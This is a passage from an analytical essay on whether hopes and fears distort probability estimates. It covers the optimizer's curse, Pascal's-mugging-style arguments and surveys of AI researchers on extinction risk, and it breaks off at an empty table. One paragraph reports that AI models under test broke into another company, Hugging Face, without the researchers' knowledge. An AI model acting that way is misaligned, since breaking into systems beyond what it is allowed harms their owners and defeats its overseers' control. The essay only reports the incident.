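The main objection, which Yudkowsky himself pressed, is that no evidence human senses could supply would ever convince someone who reasons this way of a large enough claim. Suppose the stranger promises to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, then splits the sky open and shows Ruth the machinery. There is always some chance that she is dreaming or has lost her mind. If that chance is one in 10¹², what she sees can favour his story by at most about 10¹² to 1. By Bayes' theorem, her odds then rise only from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to about 1 in 10⁸⁸, so she would still have to dismiss the claim.

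The penalty depends on the number of people affected, not on the amount of value. If the stranger promised to make one being 10¹⁰⁰ times happier than any human has ever been, Hanson's argument would not lower the probability that the promise is true.

The penalty is largely irrelevant to Ruth's question. It concerns whether one person can affect a great many others, and she is only asking whether disease will end. If it does, billions of people will benefit, but the forecast doesn't imply that she has unusual influence.

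The penalty matters more for claims that people alive today can determine humankind's whole future. If 10³⁰ people will live after us, the roughly ten billion alive now are about one in 10²⁰ of the total, and it would be surprising to find oneself among them. One reply is that somebody has to live early, and we know from the date that we do. Whether this removes the surprise depends on how people should reason about their place among everyone who ever lives, which philosophers still dispute.

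### The highest of many estimates

A more ordinary reason to distrust large claims applies even if nobody lies. Ruth usually hears about possible futures that somebody has singled out as especially probable or important, and the estimates for these are likely to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse.

Suppose a researcher estimates the chances of 20 possible catastrophes, each with a true probability of one in a million. The estimates are unbiased but imprecise, with a standard error of one order of magnitude, so about two thirds of them will be between a tenth of the true figure and ten times it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the highest of the 20 estimates will on average be 1.87 orders of magnitude too high, which is a factor of about 74. The researcher will then report a chance of roughly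 74 in a million for a catastrophe that is no more likely than the other 19.

The error grows with the number of possibilities:

| Possibilities compared | Average error of the highest estimate, in orders of magnitude | As a factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 74 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 320 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1,700 |

If a researcher ranks futures by expected value, the top one may be there because its probability, its value or both were exaggerated. This could easily be mistaken for an effect of extremity, but hope and fear play no part in it. A very high expected value is therefore a reason to check both numbers, but not to assume that the probability is the wrong one.

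### How far should an estimate shrink?

To correct for the curse, the researcher can move each estimate towards a prior, meaning what it was reasonable to believe before making the estimate. Let *m* be the typical probability of such catastrophes, τ how widely their true probabilities vary, and σ the standard error of the estimates, all measured in orders of magnitude. If both spreads follow bell curves, then

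corrected estimate = m + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (estimate − m)

In the example above, all the catastrophes were equally likely, so τ is 0 and every estimate should shrink all the way to one in a million. If the true probabilities vary as much as the errors do, the fraction is 1/2 and the estimate should move halfway. Once the researcher has corrected every estimate this way, the highest one is no longer too high on average.

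The difficulty is finding a basis for the values of *m* and τ. The next table shows what happens to an estimate of 1% with a standard error of one order of magnitude.

| Typical probability | True probabilities vary little (τ = 0.5) | They vary as much as the errors (τ = 1) | They vary widely (τ = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 630 | 1 in 320 | 1 in 160 |

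The same 1% probability becomes 1 in 160 under one set of assumptions and 1 in 160,000 under another. Someone comparing medical charities can base a prior on hundreds of earlier trials, but there is no such record for human extinction.

The figures in the table are also medians, so the true probability is as likely to be above them as below. To calculate an expected value, Ruth needs the average, which is higher because a few high possible probabilities raise it. When the median is 1 in 10,000, the average is nearly 4 in 10,000. When the median is 1 in 630, the average is about 1.2%, slightly more than the original estimate. If she thinks catastrophes differ enormously in probability, correcting for the curse may not lower the expected value.

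### Are the estimates of existential risk 50,000 times too high?

The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applied the optimizer's curse to existential risks, here meaning threats that might wipe out humankind. In the model, a researcher estimates the probabilities of 100 threats. The true probabilities follow a power law with a minimum of one in ten million, in which a threat ten times as probable is ten times as rare. The estimates have a standard error of two orders of magnitude, a figure titotal based on how widely experts disagree.

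In repeated simulations, the median overestimate of the highest-ranked threat's probability was a factor of about 60,000. Typically, that threat appeared to have a probability of around 1% when its true probability was around one in a million. With only ten threats, the median overestimate fell to a factor of about 1,000.

Threats with more uncertain estimates were also exaggerated more. In another simulation, half the threats were "grounded", with a standard error of one order of magnitude, and half were "speculative", with a standard error of two. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, when the grounded one was really four times as dangerous as the speculative one. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. Differences in uncertainty could produce a gap of that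 size, though this doesn't show that Ord was wrong.

GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, divided its estimate of the benefits of deworming by about eight because the estimate relied heavily on a single trial. titotal found no comparable correction in estimates of existential risk, which are not based on any trials.

The model's main weakness is its prior. Under this power law, nine in ten threats have a true probability within a factor of ten of the minimum, so the errors are far larger than the real differences between threats. The chance that at least one of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more is about one in a thousand. Ruth would have to accept a prior like this before she looked at the evidence for any particular threat.

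A commenter, dan.pandori, objected that the choice of these two ranges fully explained the result. In reply, titotal ran the model with less extreme assumptions (more variation between threats and a standard error of 1.5 orders of magnitude) and still found a median overestimate of more than 100 times. Correcting for a factor of 100 requires a much smaller adjustment than correcting for a factor of 60,000. With other combinations of assumptions, such as a few threats, small errors and a general tendency to underestimate, titotal found that the curse could disappear.

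Another commenter, Jack_S, argued that the model leaves out how people learn. According to Jack_S, various people had independently identified AI as a danger, often before anyone ranked it against other threats, and had since seen more evidence. titotal suspects that they were less independent than they appear, because people who study existential risk know and influence one another. If so, their agreement could come from one early mistake. Simulations can't settle this question about the history of the field.

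The curse doesn't necessarily change what people should do, either. A third commenter, MaxReith, noted that if every estimate is equally uncertain, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best one to work on, because correcting for the curse shrinks them all by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The order can change when some estimates are much less certain than others.

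### When the probability is only a guess

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, criticises one way of arriving at large expected values. Someone hears that a donation would save 10⁵⁰ lives and doesn't feel confident enough to give this a probability below one in a million. They therefore use one in a million and conclude that the donation will save an expected 10⁴⁴ lives. Their confusion about the claim has made them sure of an astonishing conclusion. A minimum probability of one in a million also can't work as a general rule, because two million mutually exclusive claims would then have a total probability of at least 200%.

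Karnofsky doesn't recommend replacing the guess with a tiny probability. He proposes treating the calculation as one of several ways to judge an action, and giving each less weight the more uncertain it is. In a simple version, where eᵢ is the value that each method suggests and uᵢ is its uncertainty,

combined value = Σ(eᵢ / uᵢ²) / Σ(1 / uᵢ²)

Suppose general experience suggests that a donation of this size does 10 units of good, give or take 10, while a speculative calculation suggests 1,000 units, give or take 1,000. The combined value is about 10.1, so the calculation barely changes the estimate. If the calculation were accurate to within one unit, the combined value would be about 990. Karnofsky can therefore say he would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, but would still refuse a stranger who merely claimed to offer one.

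This explains why Ruth might ignore the stranger without being certain that he is lying. But the formula relies on bell curves, in which extreme values are very rare. If there is a realistic chance that the true value is enormous, the average can be enormous too, which is why Karnofsky uses medians in his detailed example. An opponent who cares about expected value could object that he has left out the possibilities in dispute.

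### Does a 1% chance need an argument?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks many people make a similar mistake about the long-term future, which he calls a "nontrivial probability gambit" (*Epistemics (Part 10)*, 2025). When told that a claim is implausible and poorly supported, they reply that it must have at least some modest probability, such as 1%, and that the stakes are high enough for this to suffice. Thorstad objects that they offer no substantial new evidence for that probability.

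One example comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. If there is a 0.01% chance that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people, the expected number is 10⁴⁸. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then be worth 10²⁸ lives.

Much of the dispute is about the time of perils hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. Humankind would then survive four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk would raise that to five, a gain of one century. Suppose instead that the risk is 20% this century but 1 in 100,000 in each century after that. Removing this century's risk would then raise the average from 80,000 centuries to 100,000, a gain of 20,000.

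If Ruth gives the second scenario a probability of 1% and the first 99%, the expected gain is

0.01 × 20,000 + 0.99 × 1 ≈ 201 centuries

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes, argues that it isn't enough to show that the time of perils is unlikely, since a 1% chance of it would matter far more than a 99% chance of the alternative. In this example, its probability would have to be below 1 in 20,000 before it contributed less than the constant risk does.

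Thorstad replies that anyone can invent scenarios with high stakes. In his "time of carols", everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. If this scenario had a 1% chance of happening, preventing extinction might be a terrible idea. Thorstad would give it a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. He thinks most strong claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, because there are countless such claims and they can't all be true.

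He also points out that the time of perils combines four claims: the risk must be high now, fall within a few centuries, fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and then stay low for perhaps a million years or more. Suppose Ruth grants the first claim and gives each of the other three a 10% chance if the ones before it are true. The probability that all four are true is then 1 in 1,000, and the time of perils adds 20 centuries to the expected gain. If she gives each of the three a 1% chance instead, the probability is one in a million, and it adds only two years.

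Each further use of the gambit lowers an argument's expected value. If the argument relies on a series of claims with a 1% chance each, every claim divides the expected value by 100. Some philosophers also think that people should ignore extremely small probabilities, and Bradley Monton has proposed a threshold of 5 in 10¹⁶. Eight claims at 1% each would put an argument's probability below that threshold.

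Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments on Thorstad's essay that he had meant to explain how expected value works and had used the 1% only as an illustration. He thought Thorstad's published work was wrong to treat the hypothesis as if it could be set aside once the arguments for it were "inconclusive". Yetter-Chappell had already made an exception for cases in which an opposite scenario cancels the first, but he found the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils.

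Thorstad's charge describes one way value could distort a probability, though he doesn't show that it has. People who write 1% may believe the evidence supports it, or they may have chosen it because the future would otherwise have little effect on the result. One could test this by asking them how probable they find a claim that is equally complicated and poorly supported but matters to no one. If they said one in a million, the stakes probably influenced their 1%.

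### Is a tiny probability overconfident?

Yetter-Chappell says that ruling out high stakes requires showing that the scenario is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so". That standard is demanding, because giving a scenario a vanishingly small probability means being very confident that it won't happen. Someone who gives each of a million claims a one-in-a-million chance should expect only one of them to come true. People are rarely that accurate. In experiments with true-or-false questions, those who put their chance of being wrong at one in a million were wrong about one time in twenty.

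Even a good argument for a tiny probability might contain a mistake. If A is the argument's being sound, then

P(outcome) = P(A) × P(outcome | A) + P(not A) × P(outcome | not A)

Suppose Ruth has an argument that the time of perils hypothesis has a probability of only one in 10²⁰. She thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case she would give the hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these two gives one in a million, so her overall probability can't reasonably be much lower than that, whatever the argument implies. Ord and two colleagues made this point in 2010 about scientific estimates of very unlikely disasters.

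This reasoning doesn't justify a minimum probability for every claim. Anyone can be sure that a particular ticket in a large lottery has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning, because so many other tickets might win instead. The people in the experiments, by contrast, had only two answers to choose from. A detailed story about the next million years is more like a single ticket, whereas "humankind will survive for a very long time" covers many stories. As with the even spread over categories, which probability seems modest depends on how one divides the possibilities.

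People who give a long future a substantial probability can also be accused of overconfidence. If Ruth says there is a 1% chance that humankind will survive for a billion years, or ten million centuries, she must think that the risk of extinction in most of those centuries is tiny. Giving extinction in the millionth century a chance of less than one in a million seems just as overconfident.

Not necessarily, because that figure assumes that humankind has already survived for nearly a million centuries, which would be strong evidence that it had become very hard to destroy. Suppose the risk in the Nth century, if humankind reaches it, is about 0.27/N. The risk is then 27% in the first century, 0.27% in the hundredth and about one in four million in the millionth. Together, these risks give roughly a 1% chance of surviving all ten million centuries. So Ruth can reach 1% without claiming to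 know much about any particular century, but she has to assume that the risk keeps falling, which it might not if each new technology brought a new danger.

With the figures used here, Thorstad would need to show that the time of perils has a probability well below 1 in 20,000, even after allowing for possible mistakes in his own reasoning. Showing that it is probably false or unproven would not be enough. Yetter-Chappell would need reasons to think that the whole combination of claims is more probable than that, and that comparably bad futures don't cancel out the good ones. Anyone who then wants to spend money on reducing the risk must also show that the spending would work. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who defend giving priority to the long-term future, suggest a chance of at least 1 in 100,000 that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent an existential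 catastrophe from AI, but that estimate also needs its own evidence.

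## Do probabilities for outcomes of advanced AI follow hopes and fears?

Greaves and MacAskill's figure is one of many probabilities given for what advanced AI will do to humankind. Some people expect it to end disease and poverty, which could give Ruth her healthy world well before 2150. Others expect it to kill everyone. People on every side suspect the others of believing what suits them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to align its systems with human values, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

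### Faith, fright and comfort

The singularity is an imagined point at which machines improve themselves so fast that they leave human intelligence far behind. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compared belief in it to faith in miracles, because they thought that neither logical argument nor empirical evidence supported the belief. Fideism is belief without such support, and they noted that even many devout philosophers have regarded it as little more than wishful thinking. They did not conclude that the singularity won't happen.

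Critics say that people who foresee catastrophe have been carried away by a vivid story. In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that extra detail can make a scenario seem more probable when it should seem less so. Critics can apply that warning to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025. But he also warned that people neglect disasters nobody has experienced, which counts against those who aren't worried.

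People who think that AI will bring neither utopia nor extinction are supposed to find that view comfortable, because they can carry on with their lives and careers as before. Engelmann and colleagues found that participants were worse at recognising patterns that threatened them, which suggests how comfort could lower the probability someone gives to an outcome.

If Ruth learns that one of these charges is true of somebody, she should give that person's probability estimate less weight, but she has no reason to discount their arguments, because she can examine those herself. Having a motive also doesn't prove that a person's judgement is distorted. A researcher may long for AI to cure her father's illness and still judge accurately how likely that is.

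### Seventy-one things AI might do

Testing for such an effect requires people's ratings of both how likely developments are and how welcome they would be. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, collected both from 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, saying whether they expected the development to happen and whether they would consider it positive or negative if it did. They answered on six-point scales, which Brauner and colleagues converted to run from −100 to 100.

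| Projection | Likelihood (experts) | Value (experts) | Likelihood (public) | Value (public) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI helps me with my tasks | 87 | 60 | 39 | 18 |
| AI carries out medical diagnoses | 79 | 61 | 47 | 16 |
| AI makes society more sustainable | 32 | 67 | −3 | 8 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | −51 | 18 | −46 |
| AI considers humans a threat | −47 | −78 | −12 | −43 |
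| AI destroys humanity | −76 | −81 | −20 | −43 |
| Criminals misuse AI | 91 | −92 | 68 | −66 |

Across the 71 projections, the experts tended to give higher likelihood ratings to the outcomes they valued more. Their average ratings of likelihood and value correlate at 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.48). For the public, the correlation is 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. The two confidence intervals overlap considerably, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that the groups differ.

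The experts' correlation also depends heavily on a few projections. Calculations from the published averages show that leaving out "AI destroys humanity" and "AI considers humans a threat" lowers it from 0.27 to 0.17, a correlation that could easily arise by chance. Leaving out only the misuse of AI by criminals, which the experts rated both least welcome and most likely, raises it to about 0.35. Each average comes from only about 25 experts.

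The same figures allow a rough check of whether extremity matters as well as valence. The next table groups the projections by how far the experts' average value rating is from neutral.

| | Value 50 or more from neutral | Value closer to neutral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Welcome | average likelihood 60 (6 projections) | average likelihood 31 (27 projections) |
| Unwelcome | average likelihood 21 (11 projections) | average likelihood 12 (27 projections) |

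Experts judged welcome developments more likely than unwelcome ones, and strongly liked or disliked developments more likely than the rest. This pattern would appear if desirability and extremity both raised probability judgements, but it could also be an accident of which 71 statements the researchers chose. The strongly disliked group includes both the destruction of humanity, with a likelihood rating of −76, and criminal misuse, with a rating of 91, so almost none of its statements are rated near the group's average.

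The scale is also a poor measure of how bad an outcome would be. On average, the public rated the destruction of humanity (−43) as less negative than AI supervising people's private lives (−51). Perhaps some people took the statement as a joke or answered carelessly. If a third of them had answered at random, a true average of −65 would have come out as −43. Even someone who thinks extinction is a million times worse than surveillance can only mark both as "negative". We can therefore learn something from the study about good versus bad outcomes, but very little about the enormous differences in value that expected-value arguments rely on.

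### What the correlation can't show

Suppose everyone rates medical diagnosis by AI as good and likely, and the destruction of humanity as bad and unlikely. Likelihood and value will then correlate perfectly across these two projections, even if everyone based their likelihood ratings on the evidence alone. We would expect a correlation like this without any wishful thinking, because companies can sell a diagnostic system and hardly anybody is trying to destroy humanity.

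A correlation near zero doesn't rule out wishful thinking either, because opposing influences may cancel out, as they may have done in Cuhls and colleagues' survey. If the facts justify a rating of 60 for diagnosis and 80 for criminal misuse, and everyone's wishes add 10 to the first and subtract 10 from the second, both ratings will be 70. The public's correlation of 0.05 could hide a bias of this kind.

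Comparing people instead of projections gives slightly better evidence. Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's 15 ratings and found that experts who viewed AI more favourably also thought the developments more likely. The correlation was 0.39 among experts and 0.04 among the public, a difference unlikely to be due to chance given the group sizes. But an expert whose random 15 included many pleasant and plausible developments would have high averages for both value and likelihood, whatever her attitude to AI. As with Tichy's insiders, people who believe in a technology may also be more likely to make a career of it.

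The public's answers suggest that probability judgements may also depend on how powerful people think AI is. People who thought the developments more likely tended to see both more risk (0.21) and more benefit (0.14) in AI. Hope would explain the link with benefit but not the one with risk. Someone who thinks AI is powerful will expect it to do more, both good and bad, and will see more at stake. Similarly, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which younger people considered threats to cybersecurity both highly likely and the least welcome development.

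A better analysis would test, for each projection separately, whether the people who would welcome it most also think it most likely. This would remove differences between projections, such as diagnosis being more marketable than extinction. Delphi researchers have made such comparisons, and Brauner and colleagues have published data that others could use to do the same for AI. The analysis still would not show whether people's hopes had shaped their expectations or the other way round.

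### Optimists who allow for extinction

The experts in Brauner and colleagues' study gave each development a single rating. Asking people to divide their probability among several possible futures reveals more, because they have to say what else they think might happen. AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked respondents to do this in its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

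Researchers were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

Of the respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Among these net optimists, 48.4% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, whereas they should have given extinction almost no probability if they simply believed what they hoped. Among net pessimists, 58.6% gave at least 5% to extremely good outcomes. Over the whole sample, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

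Net optimists did still differ from other respondents. Since 57.8% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, about 78% of those who were not net optimists must have done so. But much of this gap would exist even if people's wishes had no effect, because anyone who gives good outcomes 80% has at most 20% left for bad ones.

The probabilities of the two extremes can also rise and fall together without value playing any part. Suppose Ivo thinks there is an 80% chance that such machines would transform the world, and Nadia thinks the chance is 10%. Both think a transformation would be three times as likely to go extremely well as extremely badly.

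| | Chance of transformation | Extremely good | Extremely bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ivo | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Nadia | 10% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

Ivo gives eight times as much probability to utopia as Nadia does, and eight times as much to catastrophe. They disagree about how much machines could change, not about whether the changes would be good or bad. An observer who saw only one of the two probabilities might mistake the disagreement for wishful thinking or panic on Ivo's part.

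Changes between surveys fit this explanation better than they fit a change of mood. The average probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that probabilities for both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes fell slightly, whereas the average for extremely good outcomes should have risen if researchers had become more hopeful.

### Two questions that don't fit together

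In the survey, Grace and colleagues also asked 1,321 researchers directly for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half said 5% or less, but the average was 16.2% because some gave very high numbers.

Researchers gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of only 9.0%, lower than the figure for extinction or permanent disempowerment. This is surprising because most people would count both as extremely bad, and the question about extremely bad outcomes told researchers to assume that the machines would exist. Some may have thought that disempowerment needn't be so terrible, or that weaker AI could cause extinction by helping someone to make a virus.

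Partition dependence is another candidate, because the direct question suggests two possibilities and the other question lists five. In the simple formula used earlier, a pull of *w* = 0.24 and an underlying probability of 5.5% reproduce both averages:

0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 5.5% ≈ 16.2%

0.24 × 20% + 0.76 × 5.5% ≈ 9.0%

The formula has two adjustable numbers, so it would fit many pairs of averages, and the match proves little. The match does show that a modest pull can explain a difference that someone might otherwise attribute to fear.

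Forecast dates also vary with the wording of the question. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could take over every *occupation* only by 2116. If hope or fear changed a forecast by a few years, the effect would be hard to detect when differently worded questions produce dates 69 years apart.

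### Does a story about AI raise the probability?

Grace and colleagues' survey includes a small experiment on whether stories inflate fears. Each researcher received a randomly chosen version of the extinction question. One version asked about future AI advances in general, and another asked about extinction or disempowerment through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first.

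| Question | Average in 2022 | Average in 2023 | Median in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 15.7% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 20.5% | 19.4% | 10% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | 14.4% | 5% |

In both years, researchers gave the narrower possibility a higher probability on average. Given the group sizes and spread of answers in 2023, a gap of 3.2 points would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern when people judged a flood caused by an earthquake to be more likely than a flood from any cause. The phrase about control adds little vivid detail, and a full narrative might have a larger effect. The phrase may also have reminded researchers of a possibility that those who read the general question had overlooked.

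Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used more dramatic material in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people, they showed some participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. People who saw the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophic risks but remained just as worried about immediate ones. But Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may worry people because it seems especially disastrous, especially likely, or both. Headlines about extinction could make people dwell on how bad it would be without changing how likely they think it is.

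Outside experiments, publicity seems to have had little effect on researchers' estimates. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI companies released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and two widely signed letters warned the public about AI. If dramatic warnings strongly affected the estimates, they should have risen noticeably, but the average for the general question rose by half a point, and the average for the question about control fell by about one. Only about 150 people answered each version in 2022, so these comparisons could miss a change of a few points.

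Researchers who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities of catastrophe. People who often imagine a catastrophe may come to find it more plausible, as Szpunar and Schacter's students did with ordinary events. The researchers may also have learned good arguments for worrying, or have started thinking about the subject because the risk already seemed high to them. We can't tell from one survey whether the thinking or the high estimate came first.

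Real events are even harder to interpret, because they can be both vivid and informative. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that during a test its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, without the knowledge of the OpenAI researchers running the test. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, this and similar incidents brought the fear of AI catastrophe into the mainstream.

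Suppose that before the break-in, Nadia put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and said that such a break-in would be twice as likely if AI was going to cause a catastrophe as if it wasn't. Her odds should then rise from 1:19 to 2:19, a probability of about 9.5%. If she now says 30%, something else has also influenced her, perhaps the drama of the event or details she hadn't anticipated.

### The survey published in September 2026

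AI Impacts published its fourth survey during this argument, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024, long before the summer's incidents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives the main results for 1,580 respondents.

| | 2023 survey | December 2024 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average probability of extinction or disempowerment | 16.2% | 18.3% |
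| Median probability | 5% | 10% |
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled while the average rose by only two points. People favour round numbers, so when nearly half of them say 10% or more, a few people moving from 5% to 10% can double the median. Across all versions of the question in the new survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, only just enough to bring the median to 10%.

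Researchers also disagree widely, which a single median doesn't show. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%. If hopes or fears explain one researcher's 25%, we should also ask what explains her colleague's 1%. With disagreement this wide, many researchers must be badly wrong, but we can't tell from the spread whether their estimates are too high or too low, or why.

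Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted responded, and those with strong fears or strong hopes may have been keener to answer. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have published less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list. Those researchers know the newest systems best but also have the most to gain from them, so we can't assume that including them would make the average more accurate.

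Some people may also answer 10% because they have read that figure elsewhere. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question, and their answers centred on 10%. The models could have picked up this figure from human writing about the surveys. A researcher who has repeatedly read that her colleagues say 10% could also repeat it. Her answer would then add little information to theirs, even if neither hope nor fear had affected it.

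### Insiders, outsiders and the public

If enthusiasm raises expectations, the people most committed to AI should expect the most from it. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public, found roughly this pattern. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the panel's forecasts. Experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. The median expert expected far less progress than the heads of leading AI companies.

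In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, also reported in Portfolio, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. So experts are more hopeful than the public, as well as more convinced that progress will be fast. But they also know more, and the heads of AI companies know things that most experts don't. Those company heads also need investors, so what they say in public may differ from what they believe.

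Coxon and Hubinger complicate this account because they worked at the company whose systems they feared. Employees who believed whatever was good for business would be unlikely to make a frightening forecast. But people who already think the risk is high may be more likely to take up safety work, just as hopeful physicists may be more likely to stay in their field.

Much of what the panel is asked to forecast isn't good or bad in itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This forecast concerns the size of AI's impact, not whether the impact is good or bad. An expert who dreads AI and another who longs for it could both agree with it, so their agreement isn't evidence about the influence of hope.

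Some of the panel's figures are easy to mistake for probabilities. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, describes how the institute reworded one result. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely resembled a "rapid" scenario. Suppose Ivo is certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of his colleagues will still call it rapid. Nadia thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will call it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both answer 23%, but Ivo gives rapid progress no chance. Anyone who read his answer as a probability would wrongly attribute to him a hope or fear of rapid progress.

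### Does AI arrive just in time?

A person's hopes might influence the date she predicts for advanced AI. If she expects AI to cure ageing, she has a strong reason to want it before she dies. The writer Kevin Kelly used the name "Maes–Garreau law" for the suspicion that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just within their own lifetimes.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive just before the end of their own expected lifetimes. They collected 95 dated predictions, going back to 1950, and compared each date with the forecaster's life expectancy. If the claim were true, a 40-year-old with 40 years left would tend to predict human-level AI in just under 40 years, and a 70-year-old with 15 years left would tend to predict it in just under 15. They found no such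 pattern.

More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the forecaster was writing. Such a date is near enough to interest readers and far enough away that nobody will check it soon. Fear of death would not explain why people of different ages, in different decades, chose the same interval.

The test can detect only one kind of wish. Someone who wants AI within her lifetime might be satisfied with any date before her death, and a 30-year-old who says "in 20 years" can expect to live well past that date. Some forecasters did not want AI to arrive, and those who feared it would have had a reason to predict a date after their own deaths. In a mixed group, the effects of the two wishes could cancel out. The predictions are also dates, so they are only weak evidence about whether hope affects probabilities.

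### Forecasts of progress that proved too low

Several forecasts of AI's abilities have been far too low, the opposite of what we would expect if hopes and fears about AI had greatly inflated people's expectations. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave an 8.6% chance. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

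Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey expected it to be 27 years before AI could solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as those with a million-dollar Clay Institute prize. The Los Angeles Times reports that by September 2026 people were already using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Not all of these are as hard as the prize problems, but the respondents' forecast of 2050 looks late.

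AI Impacts' respondents have also brought forward their date for high-level machine intelligence in each survey since 2016, from 2061 to about 2060, then 2047 and now 2042. People who used all their evidence well would sometimes move their forecasts earlier and sometimes later, because they couldn't predict which way new evidence would change them. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that respondents had been too cautious, but that would happen by chance a quarter of the time, and the respondents weren't the same each time.

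These errors give some support to the charge that people dismiss advanced AI because doing so is comfortable, since those who expected little were the most mistaken. But caution explains the errors just as well. Forecasters who are used to disappointing technologies may expect slow progress in everything, including things that nobody hopes for or fears. Underestimates also don't rule out wishful thinking among enthusiasts, because if hope had raised a superforecaster's estimate from 1% to 2.3%, the estimate would have been more accurate but still biased.

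People who expected rapid progress have not consistently done better either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate on questions about AI in 2025, and the second group's small advantage could have been due to chance. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about how much those scores will matter.

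Even a perfect record on such questions would leave the main dispute open. The probability that highly capable AI will cause a catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(catastrophe | capability)

and resolved forecasts of test scores and mathematical problems bear mainly on the first factor. Suppose Ruth had given such AI a 20% chance of arriving this century, a 5% chance of causing extinction if it did, and a 50% chance of ending disease. After seeing how badly forecasters underestimated its progress, she raises the 20% to 60%.

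| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
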